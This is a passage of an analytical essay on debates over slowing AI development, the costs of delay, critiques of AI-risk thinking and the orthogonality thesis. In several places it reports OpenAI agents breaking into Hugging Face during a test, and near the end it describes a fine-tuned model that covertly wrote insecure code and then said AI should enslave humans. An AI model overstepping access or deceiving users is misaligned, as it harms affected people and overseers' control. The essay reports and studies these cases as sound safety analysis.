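Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar had persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime. He worried that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or germ can keep spreading. Making one might not require rare materials or large factories, so a small group could do it.

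Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that companies and governments complied, and scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

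Advanced AI has proved easier to inspect than Joy feared. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make, so in this respect it is closer to a nuclear weapon than to a germ. Governments would still have to want to inspect it. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points to many precedents for efforts on this scale when political will was strong, but it is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country.

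### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, so people would have a say before anyone built a machine able to rule them.

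A July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed a milder measure called pacing, which means regulating when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter called for governments to do this internationally. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want, and want only to prevent much faster progress. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

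Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group with greater abilities might do.

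He still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is fair for alignment research but weaker for government, since lawmakers could have used the time to write rules and train inspectors.

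Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

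Amodei now wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could extend this period and could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't specify the thresholds. If a company produced a new model every four months and had to wait three more months before using each one to develop the next, it would go from three generations a year to fewer than two. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

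Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. That period is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in law. He has a reason for the difference, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If it can't, going more slowly may still lead to the same disaster.

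OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, went further in principle. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure what a model could do with access to a bank account and a month to plan.

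Others want development to stop. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) begs AI developers to stop work on self-improving systems until there is clear evidence they are safe. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress has passed neither, though The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November elections have made some safety legislation more likely.

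### AI 2040

The most detailed description of a long delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers the scenario, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

The two governments first develop ways to check on each other, then limit what anyone may do with very large collections of chips. Companies must publish their research, though not the finished models, so nobody gains much by racing to make a discovery in secret. Regulators steer progress towards larger training runs and away from cleverer algorithms, because inspectors can't see a new algorithm the way they can see a data centre. Either government could also destroy the other's computers in response to cheating.

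This would hardly feel like a delay, since a footnote in the scenario has the world economy growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year. Defenders of Plan A doubt that a complete shutdown for several decades would be safer. They expect any treaty to collapse eventually, and by then a secret project might be in the lead if everyone else had stood still.

The scenario ends with humans handing power over to AI in 2040, after alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people begin to trust the machines in 2039. Ten years of caution would therefore leave billions of people about two years to understand the decision and agree to it. In this scenario, the delay is meant to make giving up control safe, although delay could instead serve Amodei's hope of keeping humans in charge.

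A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement complains that the plan neglects politics. The reader argues that by the time Washington took superintelligence seriously enough to make a deal with China, it would probably want to take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. The United States once banned alcohol, the reader points out, so drastic measures are not unthinkable. In the scenario, the treaty comes before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project has since conceded that it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

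### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom made the best-known estimate of what delay would lose in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that if our descendants settled the surrounding supercluster of galaxies and ran minds on computers powered by its stars, every century of delay would lose the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives.

Bostrom argued that someone who cares equally about all possible future people should accept very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 per cent of that time.

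In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive, and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die before long without it.

He supposes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. If the risk never rises, the average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. That gives 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,429 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy when

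(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

This compares building the machine now with never building it. People could also wait a year for safer methods. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today, so that going ahead gives each person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. An average of 40 remaining years means that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Waiting therefore gives roughly one more ordinary year, followed by a 97.5 per cent chance of still being there for the launch. If the risk has fallen to *y* by then, the two choices are equal when

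1 + 0.975 × (1 − *y*) × 1,400 = 1,120.

The answer is *y* ≈ 18 per cent, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. The required cut is 2.2 points if the risk starts at 10 per cent, but only 1.2 points if it starts at 50 per cent, because people lose less by missing a launch that has a 50 per cent chance of killing them.

Bostrom's own formula for the best length of wait agrees with this. It is

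*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If *p* is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and the risk at launch is between 3 and 4 per cent. On the same assumptions, a six-week delay for the whole world would be worth it if it cut a 20 per cent risk by about 0.2 points.

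Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that stage and then pause, often for months or a few years. This resembles Amodei's complaint that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Despite the proposed pause, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

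### Whose lives are at stake

The heart patient decides only about his own operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who refused. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people with long and comfortable lives ahead of them. A healthy teenager might reasonably object to risking the sixty years she has left so that an 80-year-old stranger can have a thousand more.

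Average life expectancy also treats a small chance of a very long life as equal to the certainty of an ordinary one. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average is 56 years, well above 40, even though everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. When he allows for this reluctance, the best delays get longer, but usually not by much.

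The most important omission in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is future generations. Jonas thought that humanity could continue although each of its members dies, so he would not have accepted that we are all already on the operating table. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse its standpoint all things considered, and that he offers it as one element in a more complicated view. He argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, so giving even a little weight to the distant future would favour much more patience.

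Slower AI development need not slow medicine. Ralston argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without the dangers of superintelligence. If he is right, fewer people would die because of a delay. In one of Bostrom's examples, doctors are on course to reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, and waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

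### Thiel's fear of the enforcers

The investor Peter Thiel fears intelligent machines less than he fears whoever would have the power to stop them. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it. Frightened people would then accept an inescapable world government that could halt dangerous science everywhere. Douthat replied that such a ruler might well use the tools Thiel was building. This was a fair point, because Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people.

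One can take the danger seriously without sharing Thiel's theology. The machine-breakers in Erewhon destroyed more than machines, and Bostrom also lists a drift towards totalitarian rule among the ways a pause could go wrong. A pause might also exempt the armed forces and push AI research into secret military projects, or last so long that nobody ever gets the benefits.

But a world without restraint could also produce a tyrant, as Herbert saw, if one government or company gained machines that nobody else could match. Limited inspection has worked without a world state. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the 1960s, and the countries they visit still govern themselves.

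The longer a ban lasts, the more power its enforcers may need. For a few years, inspectors could probably watch the chip factories and the largest data centres and leave everyone else alone. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If that continued for several decades, someone might be able to build a dangerous system on computers that millions of people own, and inspectors would then have to search private homes.

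## The case against reasoning from these visions

Several critics think nobody should plan around the belief that AI might end humanity or transform it. They reject visions of both paradise and ruin, but their reasons differ, and a reader can accept one without the others. Some argue that the visions are an ideology that benefits the people who spread them. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the frightening machine in these visions is really a description of the modern company. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Literary scholars object that the best-known visions come from too few places.

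### An ideology with a family history

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, people in the first four want to remake humans with technology and spread intelligence into space. People in the last three want to reason carefully about how to do the most good, including for people who may live millions of years from now.

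In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind this bundle to eugenics, a movement that sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the movement's racism and ableism persist among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can, and that talk of "safety" helps those people evade accountability.

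Some of transhumanism's links to eugenics are easy to confirm. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 list of threats to humanity included the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive before it mattered. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation into statistics, and researchers who study racial bias in algorithms routinely use correlation.

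The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants a worldwide ban on what OpenAI is trying to build. A shared ideology can't by itself explain both positions.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an AGI is meant to do everything, so it has no defined use to test it against, whereas engineers can test a bridge against a stated load. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks. For example, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built software that transcribes spoken Māori, and any fluent speaker can check the results. But a defined task isn't enough if a general system performs it, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had quite a narrow task.

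### Warnings that benefit the builders

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that AI executives make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, justify enormous spending by racing to build the machine, and escape democratic control by claiming a special responsibility. Each company also says that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, and so treats going faster as a way of being safe.

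His best evidence is from November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. This shows that a safeguard failed as soon as it threatened the business, but not that the warnings were insincere.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a harder case. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that slowing the technology down would probably be good if people could do it "elegantly", but that without a coordinated global slowdown, development continues at breakneck speed. This fits the pattern O'Sullivan describes, since Clark treats the race as a given while his own company takes part in it. But an honest person caught in a race would say the same, so we can't tell from the statement whether he is one. O'Sullivan's account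 doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares at all, because they have no such product to sell and want these products banned.

He also argues that fear of future machines draws attention away from people whom AI harms now. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse so that software can learn to filter them. These harms are real, but he offers little evidence that concern about future machines reduces concern about them. His American example is an executive order that placed its strictest duties on the makers of the largest models, but President Trump had revoked it more than ten months before the essay appeared. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in 2025 with survey experiments on about 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people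 more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so the result may not apply to lawmakers, whose time may be scarcer.

Present harms and long-run risks can both be real, and some remedies would help with both. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research, and Yudkowsky could support both measures.

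Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. If a company says that only it can be trusted with a dangerous technology, listeners should ask what it stands to gain. But readers can check the steps of Good's argument about machines that design better machines, whoever profits from its conclusion. The charge of ideology therefore gives them good reason to distrust some of the people making such arguments, but little reason to reject the arguments themselves.

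The science journalist Adam Becker combines the charge of ideology with objections to the science in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that the book opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include "perfect health, immortality". The AI pessimists and the billionaires evidently hope for similar futures. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues that repairing Earth is always a better choice than moving to Mars, because Mars is cold, has low gravity and lacks oxygen and water. He seems right about most disasters, since Earth would still have air and oceans even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

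Endless growth also fails on arithmetic. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years. These are strong objections to cities on Mars and to endless growth, but they don't affect the claim that a machine could take control on Earth long before then.

### The company as the feared machine

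In 2017, Musk gave the example of an AI tasked with picking strawberries that ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argues that real technology companies behave like this when they pursue market share regardless of the harm to others. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his claim that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Chiang doesn't want to abolish capitalism, but in a passage reproduced in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he asks companies to "wake up" and reconsider their goals, as people sometimes do after a shock.

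Others have made similar comparisons. Wiener wrote in 1950 that an organisation that uses people as cogs is a kind of machine, even though its parts are flesh and blood. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the collective systems people form.

Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any others. Wiener feared both kinds of machine, and the two fears are consistent.

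Chiang's comparison makes the fear of machines more credible. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it needed no superintelligence. Researchers caught the company by testing cars on ordinary roads, and two of its employees later went to prison in the United States. A company consists of people who can refuse, confess or go to jail. If AI systems did all the work, those restraints would weaken. The comparison is useful for choosing precautions, such as surprise inspections, but it gives no reason to dismiss the fear of machines. Chiang's remedy, that companies recognise the consequences of their behaviour, is less promising, because a company that did so alone might lose customers to one that hadn't.

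Ted Chiang makes a separate argument against an intelligence explosion in a New Yorker essay, which University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A good compiler can make itself faster by translating its own code, but only once, because further gains require somebody to write a better compiler. The example is a fair illustration of how self-improvement can run out, but it is less convincing for language models, which can write new code.

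### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a newsletter of the same name, they deny that powerful models will transform society quickly. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and then institutions reorganise around them, which takes decades. Narayanan's lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), in the newsletter, describes how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever they needed it, and to redesign factories around the assembly line.

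Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly, an engineer would finish a job in two-thirds of the time and produce 1.5 times as much, far less than ten times. The calculation holds as long as people do the other two-thirds.

Early figures on use fit this picture. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, reports that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Reliability is one obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time may succeed at the same tasks every time, so that a company can use it for those, or it may fail unpredictably at any task. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but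 reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

The essay also distinguishes capability from power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. An extremely capable system may still have little power if people don't give it any. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for democracy, however well aligned they were, and he wants laws to prevent it. He also hopes that people equipped with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone. Chess is a discouraging precedent. Teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone for some years, but the human now adds almost nothing.

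Their position has shifted since 2025. In September of that year, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that laboratories could achieve it, and that the framework holds "unless and until" something of the kind breaks the link with the past. He still expects the effects to be slow, because a smarter model can't shorten a clinical trial that takes 10 to 15 years. "Self-improvement" might also mean only that a system tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work. Amodei says that AI is already speeding up its own development. In July 2026, however, Kirgis and colleagues reported two cases, too few to settle much, in which AI agents did all the engineering on an unpublished research question but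 the researchers who had originally worked on it rejected the result.

Other sceptics make stronger claims, which fit recent progress less well. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checked each step of Good's and Bostrom's reasoning against the record from 2023 to 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He may be right, but a plan that relies on this will fail if he is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is safer to rely on because it allows for continued improvement in models.

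Its weak point is the claim that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise during deployment, not during development. Hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly because they need money, training and permission, but an AI agent needs none of these to break into a computer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.

Slow change can also be very large. In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Electric motors replaced muscles and left the thinking to people. The argument from slow adoption is therefore a good reply to predictions of sudden abundance or mass unemployment, a much weaker reply to predictions of loss of control, and almost no reply to predictions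 of decline over several generations.

### A narrow canon

The Royal Society's 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, drew on workshops with more than 150 experts. In its announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Society asked why Western stories favour violent machines like the Terminator while Japanese stories more often present a friend or a tool. Cave and Dihal, whose survey of hopes and fears covered mainly Western works, later edited *Imagining AI* (2023) to bring in other traditions. In the description in The Living Library's *Imagining AI*, the publisher complains that Hollywood dominates what people expect even outside the English-speaking West. DeepMind helped to fund the research, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but that is not a reason to reject it.

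The Royal Society's Japanese example is Doraemon, a robot cat in a manga by Fujiko F. Fujio that began in 1969. Nobita is a lazy, unlucky boy whose failures will leave his family in debt for generations, so a descendant sends Doraemon back from the twenty-second century to help him. Doraemon lends him gadgets, which Nobita usually misuses. In one story, Doraemon has to return to the future, and Nobita picks a fight with the local bully and refuses to give up, to prove that he can manage alone and that Doraemon can leave without worrying. Forster expected people to lose their abilities when machines helped them, but in this story the machine's help has worked when the boy can do without it.

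In Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a robot to replace his dead son, then sells it to a circus because it doesn't grow. Astro Boy still spends the series protecting people, including those who despise robots. Čapek's robot Radius had less cause for grievance, yet wanted to be master over people. But Tezuka also wrote a darker story, the *Future* volume of his *Phoenix*, in which computers govern the last human cities and two of them quarrel and start a nuclear war. Saying that Japan expects friendly robots oversimplifies about as much as saying that America expects killer robots.

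In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a computer far cleverer than any person to plan its wars, but the computer finds war uninteresting compared with philosophy. It lectures to scientists instead, explaining that evolution preserves the genetic code and does little for the creatures that carry it. It never tries to rule people, serve them or take their place. Eventually it falls silent, and nobody learns whether it has died or moved beyond human understanding.

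These stories don't refute Bostrom, whose reasoning about paperclips doesn't depend on the language it was written in. The canon was never entirely English either, since Čapek wrote in Czech and Teilhard in French. But the complaint about narrowness is still a reason not to treat heaven and ruin as the only possibilities, or to assume that a greater mind must want something from us. Golem still runs on electricity, though, and a real machine that cared only for philosophy would have a reason to stop people from cutting off its power.

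## Whether greater minds would have good aims, and whether they could replace us without loss

Golem is far cleverer than its makers and doesn't share their aims. But many people think that a machine which understood physics and medicine better than we do would also understand right and wrong better, and would behave accordingly. If so, alignment would take little work on our part, and a machine that replaced us might even deserve our place.

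The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh gave a popular version of this hope in a 2026 column for Arab News. He says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and so suggests that a superintelligence might find cruelty self-defeating. But he adds that he isn't using "intelligence" in the usual sense. If his sense already includes seeing things from other people's point of view, his claim is close to true by definition, and we can learn little from it about a machine that is only very good at getting things done. He also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's idea of building something like maternal instincts into AI, which would be unnecessary if kindness came with intelligence.

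### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that greater intelligence need not bring good aims. In what he calls the orthogonality thesis, he claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money usually isn't one, since people want it for what it buys. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed final goals, there could be a mind at nearly any point. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a brilliant mind that badly wants to be stupid and so might not stay brilliant for long.

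The thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who believes his house is on fire runs outside only because he also wants to live. With Hume's premise, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Greater intelligence gives an agent truer beliefs and better means to its ends.
2. Beliefs don't motivate an agent without some desire.
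3. So an agent's beliefs can improve without limit and leave its final goals as they were.
4. So a superintelligence could know everything, including everything about good and evil, and want only to count grains of sand.

Bostrom points out that his argument doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

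Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people move from this to the much stronger claim that a superintelligence is likely to be hostile. The objection is fair, because a possible outcome can still be very unlikely, like a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order. The thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence is bound to be good, but it leaves open how likely a bad one is.

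### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want. A realist can argue against Bostrom as follows:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Careful reasoning can discover them.
3. A superintelligence would reason far better than we do, so it would discover them.
4. Anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it.
5. So a superintelligence would act well.

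Parfit was a leading defender of the first two steps. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he has the facts right and knows the agony will hurt. Parfit thought he was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind pain less. If Parfit is right, a basic preference can be mistaken, and a better reasoner might notice the mistake.

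An obvious objection is that philosophers have looked for moral truths for over two thousand years and still disagree. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared the traditions to climbers on different sides of one mountain. If he is right, a superintelligence might reach the same principles through different reasoning.

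*Underdetermination in normative ethics* concludes instead from Parfit's work that several theories can fit the same moral verdicts, with nothing to settle which theory is correct. This would matter less to people living with a superintelligence, who would care mainly about the verdicts. A bigger problem is that all Parfit's climbers are human. They were brought up by other people and mostly care how others fare, so their agreement may come from that shared background and is weak evidence about a mind with a different one.

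The fourth step is the least secure. Bostrom says that the man who ignores Tuesdays may be irrational but could still be intelligent. He could plan brilliantly, booking every painful operation for a Tuesday years ahead. A machine might likewise be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty would make moral truths matter to it. Such a machine could write excellent books on ethics and have no wish to follow their advice. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, also defends the orthogonality thesis against the moral realist.

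A realist may answer that the embezzler doesn't fully understand what he is saying. But if full understanding includes being moved, the realist has to show that a superintelligence would understand morality in this sense, since it might only predict what a very good person would say.

Even a machine moved by moral truths might not be good for us, though people who hope a greater mind will discover those truths usually assume they would like them. Superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day realise that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside, according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015).

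### Whether the case for danger uses two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis to support warnings about AI. They reduce the standard argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

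To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider it in a wider context. A chess program can't do this, so it isn't a threat. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with general intelligence couldn't ask the same.

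Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that it could think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The program could probably have all of them. But to judge whether a goal is worth keeping, an agent needs some standard, and this program's only standard is winning at Go. If it considered becoming kind, it would work out that a kind program wins fewer games, and it would stay as it was. This is why Bostrom expects most agents to keep their goals. People often change theirs, but he suggests this may be because we don't know precisely what our goals are. A man who gives up a career to spend time with his children usually cared about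 them all along.

Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees what is right but isn't motivated to do it, and ask whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the Go program does have motivation, though none of it is moral. Their objection is stronger for a machine with many conflicting goals, which could use some of them to criticise others. Language models may be more like this, since they learn from the writing of millions of people who disagree. Such a machine might reason its way to better or worse aims.

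Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do terrible damage if people designed or used it badly. So even if they are right, their argument doesn't make Wiener's missile computer any less dangerous.

### Golem's indifference

Lem's Golem rejects the purpose for which the American military spent 276 billion dollars on it, as Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could. The disappointed generals let the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have it. But thinking about its goals doesn't make Golem kind. Lem says it regards human emotions and the principles of the Gospels as redundant, a view he didn't share. While writing the book, he came to think an intellect could exist without a personality. Golem can imitate a character, but says doing so would constrain its mind.

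Golem gives lectures, but Honest Annie, an even more powerful machine in the same book, has stopped communicating with its makers. In a reader's review, blauracke (2021) recalls an article that concluded superintelligence would probably bring humanity either immortality or annihilation, and wonders why a superintelligence would bother with either.

Realists tend to assume that a machine which outgrew its makers' purposes would come to care about others, but Golem comes to care about philosophy instead. A novel can't show that such indifference to people is likely, but it can show that realists have overlooked the possibility. Indifference might not be safe, because a machine that wanted to think about philosophy on a much larger scale than Golem would need people's land and power stations.

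### Experiments on how models acquire values

If almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, a machine's aims will depend largely on how developers build it. Researchers can already study this in language models, and some of the results are surprising.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of the time it gave misaligned answers, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In a control experiment, the code had the same flaws, but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This training had no such effect. The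 first model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user.

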